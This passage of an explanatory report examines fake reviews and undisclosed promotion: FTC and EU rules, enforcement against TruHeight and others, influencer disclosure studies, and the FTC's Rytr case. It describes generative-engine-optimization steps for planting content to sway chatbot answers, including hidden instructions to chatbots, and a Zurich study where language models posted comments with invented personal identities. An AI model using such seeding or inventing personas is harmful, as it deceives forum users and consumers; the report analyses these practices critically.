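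Under the rule, a "consumer review" must appear on a site that exists at least partly to collect and display such evaluations, so a reply on a general discussion forum may not count. The reply is still a "consumer testimonial", a promotional message that consumers are likely to take as the experience of someone who has used the product. Section 465.2 applies because the employee writes the reply for the company that sells the purifier, and the customer doesn't exist.

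Disclosure cures a breach of some provisions but not of others:

| Section | Conduct | Does disclosure cure it? |
|---|---|---|
| 465.2 | Inventing a reviewer, their use of the product or their experience | No |
| 465.4 | Rewarding reviews only if they are positive, or only if they are negative | No |
| 465.5 | Hiding that a reviewer works for the business | Yes |
| 465.6 | Passing off a seller's own site as an independent source of reviews | Yes |

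Section 465.4 deals with opinions that are neither fully real nor fully invented. In an example from the FTC's Guides, a manufacturer pays real purchasers $20 each to post positive reviews on other companies' sites. The agency considers those reviews deceptive even if the reviewers disclose the payment, because the payment required the praise rather than merely influencing it. Section 465.4 covers only consumer reviews, so the gummy brand in THE CAPTION would not breach it by paying for a favourable Instagram post, though the creator would still need to hold the opinion.

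The insider provision is narrower than the duty in the Guides. It covers officers and managers who write about their own company, and businesses that spread testimonials by any employee. It may not cover a junior employee who praises the firm unprompted, although Section 5 of the FTC Act still applies.

Section 465.6 could apply to THE ARTICLE if the mattress firm publishes it on its own imitation newspaper and the site appears to give independent opinions on mattresses. The FTC's *Warning Letter* (2025) to suspected offenders notes that the trampoline sellers described earlier, who ran their own review sites, would now face civil penalties. A site that ranks products can avoid the problem by clearly disclosing which seller controls it.

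### Penalties and enforcement

A court can impose up to $53,088 per violation. If it counted each fake review separately, the penalty for 100 of them could reach $5.3 million. The maximum usually rises every year with inflation, but the White House budget office's *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* cancelled the 2026 increase because the office lacked a price figure for October 2025.

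Enforcement began slowly. By December 2025 the FTC had sent warning letters to ten companies and alleged a breach of the rule in one case, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). That case, against Growth Cave, was mainly about false earnings claims. National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026) dates the real start of enforcement to April 2026, when the agency announced a settlement with TruHeight, a seller of supplements that supposedly helped children grow taller.

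The FTC alleged that TruHeight's website carried several thousand five-star reviews that employees had written while posing as customers. The consumer group Truth in Advertising quotes one, presented as coming from the parent of a 13-year-old girl who had grown an inch. Adding "I work for TruHeight" would still have left readers believing that the girl existed and had grown. The employees had not based their reviews on their own use of the products, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *It's a Tall Tale*.

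TruHeight also allegedly bought more than 150 fake social media profiles, which bots used to post software-generated comments on the company's own pages. Truth in Advertising's *There Should Be a Price to Pay for Knowingly Lying to Consumers* attributes some of the fabricated reviews to AI chatbots, though the FTC's announcement mentions only software. The settlement imposed a $4 million judgment but suspended part of it because TruHeight could not pay. The company and its owners had to pay $750,000, according to ConsumerLab's *TruHeight to Pay $750,000 Over Claims That Supplements Help Children Grow Taller* (2026).

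In May 2026 the Justice Department and the state of Illinois sued Premium Home Service for allegedly advertising local repair businesses that did not exist and posting five-star reviews for them. They are seeking civil penalties under the Consumer Reviews Rule, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule*. Settlements that also cover other conduct are a weaker guide to the penalty for fake reviews. Shein agreed in November to pay $100 million over FTC allegations that it misled customers about the authenticity of its reviews, but the allegations also covered delivery times and the origin of its cotton, according to D'Innocenzio (2026) in *Shein to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations*.

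### The European bans

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive lists practices that are always unfair, and two entries apply directly to invented customers. Point 22 prohibits traders from posing as consumers and from falsely claiming, or creating the impression, that they are not acting for business purposes. Point 23c, added in 2019 and applicable since May 2022, prohibits submitting false consumer reviews or endorsements to promote a product, or commissioning someone else to do so. It also prohibits misrepresenting genuine ones.

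In the original Hallam reply, an employee acting for a trader poses as a consumer, which is almost exactly what point 22 prohibits. Nobody has to prove that Hallam paid for the reply, that the forum is a review site or that the reply changed anyone's decision. The rewritten version complies with point 22 because the employee no longer pretends to be a consumer.

Point 23c's reference to commissioning matters because many sellers use middlemen. *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026) describes sellers who use platforms such as Facebook to offer free products or commissions for five-star reviews. It also describes specialised websites that coordinate people or bots to post them.

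### How brand seeding works

In its older form, brand seeding is aimed at the people reading a thread. A firm finds a discussion where someone wants a recommendation, and posts an answer in a customer's voice, perhaps with a second account to agree. The newer aim, mentioned in the first section, is to influence the answers of search engines and chatbots. Seeding for that purpose is part of generative engine optimization (GEO), which means adjusting web content so that AI systems cite it. The June 2026 position paper on GEO, *Position*, describes how commercial GEO services work, roughly as follows:

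1. The service uses a language model to list many versions of a question that buyers might ask, such as "quietest air purifier for a bedroom".
2. For each version it writes a text that closely resembles the question, so that the chatbot's search step is likely to find it. The paper calls this a retrieval booster.
3. It adds a ranking shifter, a passage meant to change how the chatbot ranks or describes the product after finding the text. A satisfied customer's story could serve this purpose.
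4. It posts the texts on sites that the chatbot tends to cite on the subject, such as Reddit.
5. It keeps putting the questions to the chatbot, records how often and how prominently the brand appears, and revises the texts.

The paper expresses the two kinds of text as optimisation problems. The writer chooses a booster *b*, within a length limit, to maximise E[Sim(*q*, *b*)], its expected similarity to the questions *q* that people are likely to ask. The writer chooses the shifter to maximise E[U(*q*, *t*; C(*q*))], where C(*q*) is the set of pages the system retrieves for a question and U measures how much the product *t* gains in ranking or exposure in the answer.

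Small gains can matter because the system passes only a fixed number of top-scoring pages to the chatbot. If that number is five, a planted reply in sixth place has no effect on the answer, but a slight rewording that lifts it to fifth makes it a source. The choice of pages is also unstable. The paper reports a small test with 30 pairs of questions and seven OpenAI and Google models, in which minor rewording of a question changed the sites the systems cited. With Google's Gemini models, this happened for every pair. A seeder therefore has good reason to cover many phrasings.

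GEO can be done without deceiving anyone. Hallam could publish its noise measurements in a form that chatbots find easily, and the paper classes this as benign. It reserves "malicious" for fabricated statistics, fake endorsements and hidden instructions to the chatbot. Southern (2026) reports in *Claude's New Rules Target Fake Sources Built To Sway AI Answers* that Anthropic's usage policy now explicitly mentions seeding AI answer sources with misleading content.

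Seeding also weakens disclosure. A chatbot that summarises the honest Hallam reply might drop the words "I work in marketing at Hallam" and keep the 22-decibel figure. *Position* proposes that chatbots label an answer when the pages behind it show clear commercial signals, such as affiliate links or sponsorship tags in their code. That would help with openly sponsored pages and affiliate reviews, but a made-up customer's forum post carries no such signal. *Position* recommends that platforms rank covert content lower or exclude it, but they have to detect it first.

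### Whether hiding the motive pays

According to *Position*, firms that hide their commercial motives outperform those that advertise openly because they get their message into apparently neutral evidence without paying for a labelled placement. This advantage, the paper argues, pushes the other firms towards covert methods. The paper cites George Akerlof's 1970 analysis of the used-car market, in which buyers can't tell good cars from bad, so they won't pay enough for good ones and honest sellers withdraw.

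The paper argues this from theory and does not measure the effect. The academic experiments it reviews test whether altered text moves a product up in a chatbot's answer. They don't compare the same promotion with and without a disclosure.

The e-book experiment described in the previous section comes closer. The warning and labels probably had at most a moderate effect on which books people chose, though the chatbot promoted the books itself rather than relying on planted posts. If seeding works similarly, hiding the motive would give a firm at most a modest advantage with each reader. The larger gain might come from getting into the answer at all, if forum moderators remove open advertising but leave planted replies alone. A firm has to weigh these gains against the consequences of being caught, which now include civil penalties and, as the marketers behind the fake fan accounts found,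 a furious audience.

A direct test would involve posting matched replies with and without a disclosure and counting how often chatbots repeated each kind. The replies without a disclosure would deceive the forum's members.

### The covert accounts on a debate forum

Researchers at the University of Zurich deceived forum members in this way between November 2024 and March 2025, though they were studying political and social argument. They used language models to reply to people on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum whose members post an opinion and invite others to change it. For each post, the system generated 16 replies, another model selected the best in a tournament, and one of the team's accounts posted it after a random delay. For some replies, the researchers first used models to guess the member's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from past posts. The forum's moderators revealed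 the experiment in April 2025 and later released the comments, and Reddit banned the accounts.

*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of those comments. In 42.9% of them, the AI-written text included a first-person claim to an identity, such as a demographic group, a profession or an experience like surviving trauma. One comment includes the words "I work in tech". Personal experience was used as support in 64.7% of the comments, and formal credentials in only 3.9%. Most were written as if by someone who had seen or lived through something, like the satisfied customer in THE FORUM ANSWER. Adding "I'm an AI" to "I work in tech" would fail for the same reason as adding "I work for Hallam" to the invented customer's story.

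The percentages are approximate because another language model assigned the labels. Jaidka and Ahmed checked 100 of the identity labels and found no systematic errors. But one excerpt they print as an example of an appeal to experience defends school detention without mentioning any experience.

The analysis shows that models can produce invented identities in bulk when someone builds a system to persuade. It does not show how often an ordinary assistant would invent one unasked, because the researchers had told the models not to prioritise ethics, and the comments came from three models with no record of which wrote what. The analysis also did not compare the effect of comments with and without invented identities, so it does not show that the identities changed minds.

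### Composites, actors, virtual influencers and polished reviews

Suppose Hallam merges three real customers into "Priya, 41". One found the purifier quiet, another found it cheap to run, and the third slept better. The Guides let an advertiser reword an endorsement if the new wording doesn't distort it, but Priya does not exist and no customer reported all three benefits. A note that Hallam has changed her name would reinforce the impression that she is real. Hallam could quote the three customers separately or report in its own voice what buyers have said.

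The FTC does not treat an invented customer as an endorser when viewers can see that the scene is fictional. Its example is a television commercial in which one supermarket shopper praises a detergent and another promises to try it. If an advertiser instead stages a "hidden camera" scene in a cafeteria, viewers may take the diners for real customers, so the advertiser must disclose that they are actors. That label works because it withdraws the claim that real customers are speaking. The equivalent label on the Hallam reply, "this customer is fictional", would be honest but would leave the reply with no purpose.

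A virtual influencer is a computer-generated character with its own social media account. Under the FTC's Guides, an endorser does not have to be a real person, so a brand that uses such a character must still disclose the deal. The character can model a pair of shoes under the word "Ad", but that label is not enough for a caption such as "these gummies fixed my sleep", because nobody had the experience. Followers who know the character is fictional may treat the line like scripted dialogue in a commercial, but others may take it literally. A safer caption would describe the gummies without mentioning the character's sleep.

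Polishing a real customer's review with AI is usually harmless, because the person, the use and the experience are still real. Suppose the customer in THE FAN POST gives the assistant rough notes: "comfy, bit narrow, worn for a week". If the assistant adds "I walked ten miles in them on day one", the post describes an experience the customer never had. Part 465 would not apply to the customer, who isn't a business, but the post would still mislead readers. The Guides also warn advertisers against editing reviews in ways that misrepresent what consumers think, so a shoe company polishing this review can correct the spelling but can't delete "bit narrow".

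## How common undisclosed promotion is and what AI drafting changes

Disguised promotion is hard to count because sponsors who hide payments from readers also hide them from researchers. Estimates of the share of paid posts that lack a proper disclosure range from about 40% to 96%. Researchers have tried to find hidden deals by judging the wording of posts, looking for visible traces of payment, or offering creators money themselves.

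### The Twitter study

The largest study, *How Much Influencer Marketing is Undisclosed?* (Ershov, He and Seiler, 2025), exam​ines more than 100 million posts on Twitter (now X) from 2014 to 2021 that mentioned the accounts of 268 brands with large followings. About 773,000 of these posts carried a disclosure such as "#ad". The paper estimates that another 19 million were undisclosed advertisements, or 96% of all sponsored posts.

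They had no payment records, so they trained a classifier, a program that sorts posts by their wording, on examples of sponsored and organic (unpaid) posts. For the sponsored examples they used disclosed posts, assuming that hidden advertisements use the same language. For the organic examples they chose unlabelled posts that contained an everyday phrase such as "laugh out loud" and none of the phrases most typical of advertising, such as "use code". On posts held back from training, the classifier correctly identified 89.2% of the sponsored examples and 91.8% of the organic ones.

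It then flagged 24% of the remaining 97 million posts as sponsored. Some of these were bound to be false alarms, since it had wrongly flagged 8.2% of the organic examples. The researchers corrected for both kinds of error:

true organic share = (0.760 − 0.108) / (0.918 − 0.108) ≈ 0.80

The classifier called 76.0% of the posts organic. It correctly identified 91.8% of organic posts and mistook 10.8% of sponsored posts for organic. These rates imply that about 20% of the posts were hidden advertisements. Adding the organic training examples back to the total lowers the figure to 18.8% of all unlabelled posts.

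Unlabelled posts outnumbered labelled ones by 130 to 1, so if even 1% of the unlabelled posts were advertisements, more than half of all sponsored posts would lack a disclosure.

The weakest part of the estimate is the 8.2% false-alarm rate. The researchers acknowledge that their organic examples may be more casual than ordinary posts, in which case the classifier's false-alarm rate would be higher on real data than in the test. If it wrongly flagged 20% of organic posts, the same formula would give about 5.6 million hidden advertisements and a non-disclosure rate of 88%. At 23%, the non-disclosure rate would be about 65%, and at 24% the formula would give no hidden advertisements.

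The researchers also trained a deliberately cautious version of the classifier, using a random mixture of all unlabelled posts as its organic examples. It gave a rate of 82%. Another version, trained on examples that ChatGPT had sorted, gave 97%. These checks make a very low rate unlikely, but both versions classify posts by their wording, not by whether anyone was paid. A fan who shares a discount code without being paid can sound sponsored. The classifier would probably miss THE CAPTION, because a post that sounds "like I just found these" uses the casual language it associates with unpaid posts.

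### The European sweep

The European Commission's *Investigation of the Commission and consumer authorities* (2024) reports that officials from 22 EU countries, Norway and Iceland checked the posts of 576 influencers, mostly on Instagram and TikTok. Nearly all (97%) had published commercial content, but only 20% systematically disclosed it. The officials selected 358 of the influencers for further investigation.

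The sweep counted influencers rather than posts, so the 80% who did not disclose systematically could include both someone who labelled nine paid posts out of ten and someone who never labelled any. The announcement does not include the authorities' method for choosing the influencers, so the percentages may not hold for influencers in general. Forty per cent of those checked promoted their own products, services or brands, so some of the commercial content had no outside sponsor.

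Officials who inspect a post can see a brand name or a discount code but not a payment, so they would miss a paid recommendation that looked like a passing remark.

### The NewsGuard test

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, knew which influencers had been offered payment because it made the offers itself. In October 2026 it emailed 60 US political influencers in the name of an invented consultancy, R&H Strategies, offering between $750 and $2,000 for a one-minute TikTok video supporting a congressional candidate whose views suited the influencer. The email asked for content that "feels organic and consistent with your usual voice and style" and told the influencers not to disclose the payment.

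According to Tech Times UK's *Twenty-one TikTok Influencers Showed Interest in Offers to Hide Political Ad Payments* (2026), 21 influencers expressed interest without objecting to the condition of hiding the payment, five refused, and two asked questions about it. The other 32 apparently didn't answer. Influencers with 50,000 to 150,000 followers were the most receptive.

The headline of NewsGuard's *Pay to Say* (2026) overstates the result by describing 21 of the 60 influencers (35%) as people who "agree" to hide the payment. They had only expressed interest in discussing the proposal. In 12 follow-up calls, nine influencers or their representatives confirmed that they would post the message without disclosing the fee. That is 15% of the 60, though NewsGuard might have obtained more confirmations if it had spoken to all 21. Nobody made a video or was paid, and one talent manager later disputed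 that the conversations amounted to accepting a deal.

The test measures willingness to hide a payment, not how often influencers do it. It also concerns political content, which the FTC's Guides do not cover. TikTok bans paid political content in the United States, so a label would not have made the video comply with its rules. Influencers who follow those rules had little reason to reply, and the 32 who did not reply may include many of them.

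### Why the estimates differ so much

Much of the variation between estimates comes from what researchers divide by. Suppose an influencer publishes 100 posts in a year, is paid for 20 of them and labels four of those 20 as advertising. The 16 undisclosed advertisements are 80% of the paid posts, 16% of all posts and 17% of the posts without a label. Researchers who count influencers instead of posts would record this one as someone who does not systematically disclose.

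In the Twitter study, the same 19 million unlabelled advertisements make up 96% of sponsored posts and 19% of all unlabelled posts. *Characterising and Detecting Sponsored Influencer Posts on Instagram* (2020) used a classifier on nearly 20,000 Instagram posts without a sponsorship tag and flagged 17.7% as hidden advertisements. *Influencer Self-Disclosure Practices on Instagram* (Bertaglia, Goanta and colleagues, 2024) classed 12.3% of all the posts in a dataset from several countries as undisclosed advertisements. Both Instagram figures are close to the Twitter study's 19% and far below its 96%.

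Researchers also differ in how they establish that a post was paid. An affiliate link is evidence of a commission, so a study limited to posts with such links does not need to interpret their tone. *An Empirical Study of Affiliate Marketing Disclosures on YouTube and Pinterest* (Mathur and colleagues, 2018) took this approach. Ershov and colleagues put its non-disclosure rates at 93.0% on YouTube and 95.4% on Pinterest. The study gives firmer evidence than the Twitter classifier's results that creators often leave out a financial tie. However, it covers only one kind of tie, and some creators may not realise that a commission needs a label.

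Estimates of undisclosed promotion also depend on what counts as disclosure. *Across Platforms and Languages* (Gui, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2024) examined 150 influencers registered with the Dutch media regulator and separated legally sufficient disclosures from insufficient ones. A researcher who accepts "#partner" as sufficient will report fewer hidden advertisements for the same influencers than one who doesn't.

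Finally, the samples come from different countries and years. Ershov and colleagues cite rates of 40% to 60% for a sample of German Instagram influencers, who worked under strict rules, and 50% to 80% in small checks by authorities in France, Spain, Britain and Ireland. Inadequate disclosure seems to have been common wherever researchers looked, and usually more common than adequate disclosure, but the evidence does not support 96% as a rate for influencer marketing in general.

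### Two cases from 2026

Payment records can show that a promotion was paid for, which a classifier can only infer. In June 2026, POLITICO's *‘Unbelievable how accurate’* described PayPal records concerning the promotion of Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on future events. A person with access to the data had shown the records to POLITICO's reporters. According to Ifrah Law's *I Predict the FTC and Class Action Plaintiffs May Have a Problem*, more than $2.5 million went to over 800 people in 14 months, and Polymarket's chief marketing officer made payments from a personal account.

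POLITICO's *How paid influencers hype Polymarket’s odds* (2026), another copy of the report, says reporters confirmed the identities of about two dozen payment recipients. At least 20 of them promoted Polymarket after the payments began, posting about it a combined total of at least 490 times on X without clearly disclosing a paid partnership. A company spokesperson called the partnerships standard business practice.

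The 490 posts are a minimum, because the reporters identified only a small fraction of the recipients. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many of the other 780 or so people also posted.

The FTC has not confirmed that the posts broke its rules. It did not answer Politico's questions about whether those rules apply to prediction markets, according to the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. However, a former FTC deputy general counsel told Politico that the arrangement probably required disclosure. The National Association of Consumer Advocates has sued Polymarket and two of its executives, according to Kelley Drye's *All Bets are Off as Polymarket Faces Lawsuit Over Influencer Campaigns*.

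The lawsuit also relies on a *Wall Street Journal* investigation of more than 1,100 TikTok videos. CBS News' *Polymarket launches probe after Wall Street Journal report alleges deceptive marketing* (2026) reports that most of the videos showed fake trades on dummy sites, and that together they falsely showed customers winning $1.9 million. Those claims would still have been false if the videos had been labeled as sponsored. Polymarket said it was auditing its promotional content.

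For music, the evidence comes mainly from influencers who are paid to promote songs. *Music influencers are getting paid to promote songs* (Gomez Sarmiento, 2026), published by NPR in July, reports on influencers who don't disclose these payments. Some creators said record labels asked them not to disclose payment, as described earlier. Their accounts show that the practice is familiar in the trade, but not what share of music posts it affects.

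### Hidden promotion before AI drafting

None of these studies recorded whether a person or an AI system wrote the posts. The Twitter data end in 2021, a year before the release of ChatGPT. Creators were therefore hiding sponsorship on a large scale when people still wrote nearly all the copy. If the true rate of non-disclosure was near 96%, AI drafting could hardly raise it, but it could still increase the number of hidden advertisements.

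Measuring that increase would require judging whether a sponsor paid for each text and whether an AI wrote it, both of which are difficult. Suppose a forum has 10,000 replies written by people and 200 written by AI, and a detector catches 90% of the AI replies but wrongly flags 5% of the human ones. It would flag 180 AI replies and 500 human ones, so people would have written nearly three-quarters of the replies it flagged. Even a perfect AI detector would not identify disguised promotion, because it would flag THE FAN POST, which an assistant drafted for an honest customer, and pass a planted reply that a marketing employee typed by hand.

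### Cost per text

Hiring people for this kind of promotion was already cheap. *An Army of Paid Creators Is Carpeting the Web With Political Content* (Bensinger and Thompson, *New York Times*, 2026) identified more than 100 creators whom a progressive group had paid up to $30 a post for videos about affordability. A mention from the Reddit agency described in the first section costs between $25 and $71.

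An assistant can draft a caption or a forum reply for a few cents at most, but the words are only part of what these sponsors buy. NewsGuard's fictional consultancy offered up to $2,000 for one minute of video because the influencer had followers who would watch it. Saving a few dollars on the script would hardly affect that price. Drafting makes up more of the cost of a planted forum answer, which doesn't need a famous name, but someone still has to maintain believable accounts and get past the moderators.

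Because AI drafts are cheap, marketers can also generate several versions of each reply and post only the best. At 16 drafts for each posted reply, the University of Zurich's system would have written about 24,500 drafts for the 1,532 comments that Jaidka and Ahmed analysed. Few clients would pay a copywriter to write 15 rejected replies for every one used.

Prices show that drafting has become cheaper. It is reasonable to infer, at least for forum posts and reviews, that this has led to more disguised promotion. But the reports the FTC cited when it adopted its rule on fake reviews do not measure how many reviews AI wrote.

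### Variety of voices

Marketers don't need AI to create many accounts that seem unconnected. Indicator's *Crying girls will make you rich* describes apps that recruit creators, sometimes dozens of them, have them open new accounts and pay them to post hundreds or thousands of videos and slideshows. One creator in the *New York Times* story posed as "Drew", a young man near Dallas struggling with grocery bills. He later said in a video that he did not live in Texas and all of it was paid for. One of his earlier videos had drawn nearly 3 million views.

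These campaigns need either a person for each face or a few people running many accounts. With text, one employee can ask an AI assistant to write as 50 customers, each with a different age, job and complaint. Jaidka and Ahmed's count of the identities claimed in the Zurich comments shows that an AI system can produce many such personas.

More varied text may also make campaigns harder to find. When Ershov and colleagues checked their classifier, positive posts with identical wording had a higher estimated probability of sponsorship than positive posts with unique wording. Identical posts often come from a brand giving many influencers the same script. An AI assistant can rewrite that script for every account, which would remove the duplicates. The study did not test AI-written variations, so this effect on detection is an inference. Texts from one model might, however, share features of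 style that reveal a campaign.

### The writer who might object

A person hired to write or post disguised promotion can refuse and can tell others about it. In NewsGuard's test, seven of the 28 influencers whose responses are known refused or questioned the condition. One who questioned it, Heather Overstreet, asked the supposed consultants whether they knew they were "technically not allowed to do that" and cited Missouri's disclosure requirements. She later posted a recording of the call on TikTok.

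The other campaigns also became public partly because someone involved talked. "Drew" confessed in a video, a person with access to Polymarket's payment data went to reporters, and content creators gave interviews to the *Wall Street Journal*. A sponsor who needs fewer people is less likely to be exposed this way. In THE FORUM ANSWER, the marketing employee can get a finished reply from an assistant without involving a copywriter or a real customer. The assistant may object, but it ordinarily has no way to warn the forum's members.

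This loss may be small, because human scruples were a weak safeguard to begin with. In NewsGuard's test, three times as many influencers showed interest as objected or raised questions. The influencers were also asked to appear in the videos under their own names, and a ghostwriter with no public reputation at stake might object less often. NewsGuard measured objections to a single offer, and no comparison of human-drafted and AI-drafted campaigns supports the further claim that replacing the writer leads to more deception.

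### A disclosure in the first draft

AI drafting could also reduce non-disclosure, because an assistant can put "Ad" at the start of a caption before the creator has thought about labels. This would help most where creators mean to disclose but do so unclearly. In the European sweep, 38% of influencers did not use the platforms' own disclosure labels, and some wrote "collaboration" or "partnership" or just thanked the brand. An assistant that has been told about the payment can easily replace such wording with a clearer label.

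There is some indirect evidence that changes to routine practice matter. In December 2019 the FTC told influencers to put the disclosure at the beginning of a post. Ershov and colleagues found that only nine of their 268 brands clearly moved their hashtags forward afterwards, but for those nine, the share of sponsored posts without a disclosure fell by about 39 percentage points more than for the rest. The nine brands may have become more careful about everything, so the study does not show that a better template caused the improvement. Prompting can work for individuals too. After Politico contacted one of the influencers paid to promote Polymarket, a "paid partnership" label appeared on at least some of his posts.

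Neither example shows whether creators would keep a label that an assistant had added. Researchers could test this by giving creators drafts with and without a label and comparing the published posts. A creator who had merely forgotten to disclose would probably leave the label in, but one who had agreed to a condition like NewsGuard's could easily delete it, and the assistant would never see the published version.

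## What responsibility falls on whoever drafts the text

An employee who plants a forum answer and the firm that wanted it planted are both responsible for it. The writer's responsibility is less clear, since a writer may neither publish the text nor profit from it. American law has long had rules on the responsibility of human drafters and suppliers, and in 2024 the FTC tried to apply one of them to an AI writing tool.

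### Agencies and other intermediaries

Section 255.1(f) of the Endorsement Guides covers advertising agencies, public relations firms, review brokers, reputation managers and "other similar intermediaries". The FTC says they may be liable for creating or disseminating endorsements that contain claims they "know or should know are deceptive". It added the word "creating" in 2023, so an agency that writes the copy can be liable even if the client publishes it.

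The words "should know" cover people who ignore evidence in front of them. The FTC uses the same phrase for endorsers. In its example, a drug company pays a dermatologist to post that an acne treatment is "clinically proven". If the company supplied a study with flaws that a dermatologist should have recognised, both are liable for the claim. If the study was sound but the company withheld a better one that found no benefit, only the company is liable.

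The rule for missing disclosures is different. An intermediary may be liable if it disseminates an advertisement without a necessary disclosure, or if it hires and directs endorsers who fail to disclose. The rule does not list drafting, so someone who writes a truthful caption for the gummy creator and hands it over without a label has a reasonable defence. The defence is weaker if they write "I just found these" knowing that the brand approached the creator first, because that sentence is itself deceptive.

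During the 2023 revision, one commenter asked the FTC not to pursue firms that provide only production services, do not help develop the content and do not directly know whether it is accurate. The FTC replied that it did not consider such firms "similar intermediaries". An AI assistant is hard to classify because it develops the content, as an advertising agency does, but may know no more about the deal than a firm that rents out cameras. Any liability would fall on the company that runs the assistant.

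### Supplying the means to deceive

A supplier can also break the law by giving others the "means and instrumentalities" of deception. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), Ferguson, who later became the FTC's chairman, traces this doctrine to a 1922 Supreme Court case involving Winsted Hosiery, which had sold shops clothing falsely labeled as wool. The company argued that it had deceived nobody because the shops knew the labels were false. The Court still held it responsible because it had given the shops the means to defraud their customers.

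The marketing employee in THE FORUM ANSWER is in the same position as those shops. The employee knows the satisfied customer is invented, so the drafter deceives nobody in the conversation, but the forum's members, like the shops' customers, do not know.

Courts and the FTC have applied the doctrine in three situations. In the first, a supplier gives sellers misleading marketing material, such as a false list price that shops repeat to customers. In the second, a supplier provides a product that is inherently deceptive or has only illegal uses, such as the punch boards that manufacturers once made for illegal lotteries in shops. In the third, a supplier provides something with lawful uses but knows, or has reason to know, that the recipient will use it to deceive. In a 1963 case, a clockmaker licensed its famous trademark to a company that used it to pass off other clocks as the clockmaker's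 own. The court held the clockmaker liable because it knew about the deception and did nothing to stop it.

Ferguson acknowledges that the doctrine becomes less coherent on closer inspection. The FTC and the courts have sometimes treated it as direct liability for the supplier's own misrepresentations, and sometimes as a form of aiding and abetting. Under the first theory, a ghostwriter can answer that the client made the misleading statement, but that answer fails if knowing assistance is enough for liability.

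### What Rytr's tool wrote

Rytr sells an AI writing service with more than 40 templates for texts such as emails, blog posts and story plots. In April 2021 it added one called "Testimonial & Review". Users chose a tone, such as "convincing" or "critical", and a level of creativity, typed a few keywords, and received up to three versions to copy. A $29 monthly subscription allowed unlimited output.

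According to the FTC's *Complaint*, announced in September 2024 together with a proposed settlement, the tool produced detailed reviews from almost no information. One user entered only "this product" and "dog shampoo" and got a review describing a dog that smelled better, shed less and had a shinier coat. Another entered "this roofing company near me" and "called them for roof inspection", and got a review that made up a profession for the reviewer (it began "I am a roofer by trade") and more than two years as a client.

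The FTC counted 24 subscribers who had each generated over 10,000 reviews. One subscriber generated more than 39,200 in December 2022 for "replica" designer handbags and watches, an average of over 50 an hour, day and night. Another generated thousands for a business whose name matched the subscriber's business email.

The FTC alleged that Rytr had supplied the means and instrumentalities of deception, and that offering the tool was an unfair practice. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. The agency alleged that the tool had little or no legitimate use, but it did not identify any published review generated by Rytr.

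### The case for holding Rytr responsible

The consumer group Truth in Advertising (2024) argued that customers bought Rytr's tool to produce fake reviews. It pointed out that honest consumers have no financial reason to pay for help with reviews, and that Rytr appeared to market its service to companies and marketers.

The consumer group Consumer Reports (2024) argued that companies should take cost-effective steps against foreseeable misuse, even when a tool also has honest uses, and that they have a greater obligation when a product's design invites misuse. It cited as precedent the FTC's successful suit against Qchex, a service that let customers create cheques on any bank account number without reasonably verifying that they controlled the account. People can create cheques for honest reasons, but the suit still succeeded. Consumer Reports stressed that this was not strict liability,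 because a company would not have to prevent misuse at any cost.

### The dissents

Ferguson and commissioner Melissa Holyoak voted against the case. Ferguson argued that the tool had an obvious lawful use, since a real customer could edit its output into an honest review. He said that people can also write false reviews with pencils, printers and word processors, and that the FTC does not treat the makers of those tools as accomplices. The software industry association SIIA endorsed this argument in its *Letter to FTC on Rytr Order* (2024).

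Ferguson supported his view with two copyright cases. In 1984 the Supreme Court held that makers of video recorders did not infringe copyright merely because customers could copy broadcasts, since the machines had substantial lawful uses. In 2005 it held that companies could be liable for distributing file-sharing software with the intent to promote infringement. On this reasoning, the FTC needed evidence of what Rytr knew or intended, not just of what its tool could do.

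*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2024) argued that the drafts were not Rytr's own representations, because users chose the tone, decided whether the review would be favourable, and could revise or discard it. Holyoak also thought an inaccurate draft could help an honest reviewer. Someone who read that a dog shampoo had reduced shedding might remember that their own dog was shedding more, and say so.

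The comparison with pencils overlooks the content the tool supplied, such as a roofer's two years of experience with a company. Holyoak's shampoo example is more persuasive, but it fits a dog owner writing one review much better than a subscriber generating 39,200 reviews of replica goods. The dissenters were right, though, that the FTC had not shown that any draft reached a reader. Their point that nobody could buy the review tool separately also weakens Truth in Advertising's argument, because subscription revenue does not show how many people paid for fake reviews.

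### The order and its reversal

The Commission finalized the settlement on 16 December 2024 by a vote of three to two. According to the Federal Register (2024), the order barred Rytr from selling any service dedicated to or promoted for generating reviews or testimonials. The order would have lasted 20 years. Rytr could keep its other tools, including its caption generator.

In letters to commenters on the settlement, FTC (2024) said that not every company offering to generate reviews was breaking the law. The majority emphasised how little input Rytr's tool needed and how much it produced. Three consumer and privacy groups had asked the FTC to make Rytr restrict prompts clearly meant to generate reviews in bulk. The majority declined because it considered the settlement's ban broad enough. Restricting those prompts would have targeted the most suspicious use while leaving honest customers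 a drafting aid, which might have answered part of Holyoak's objection.

The FTC set the order aside on 22 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025). Ferguson, by then chairman, and Mark Meador cast the only votes. Rytr had not petitioned for the change but consented to it. Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* quotes lawyers at Hogan Lovells who said the agency had reopened a decision on its own initiative only a few times in 25 years, nearly always to modify it.

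The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* gives two reasons. The commissioners concluded that the order placed an undue burden on AI innovation, contrary to the Trump administration's AI policy, and that the original complaint did not describe a violation of the law. They went through the three situations in which the means-and-instrumentalities doctrine may apply:

| Situation | Why the commissioners thought Rytr fell outside it |
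|---|---|
| Supplying deceptive marketing material | The complaint did not allege that Rytr itself had created any |
| Supplying an inherently deceptive product | Customers could use the tool for an editable first draft |
| Supplying a product with knowledge of its unlawful use | The complaint did not allege that Rytr knew, or had reason to know, that anyone used the reviews unlawfully |

They rejected the unfairness charge because the complaint did not adequately show a likely injury or weigh it against the tool's benefits.

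### What the outcome leaves unsettled

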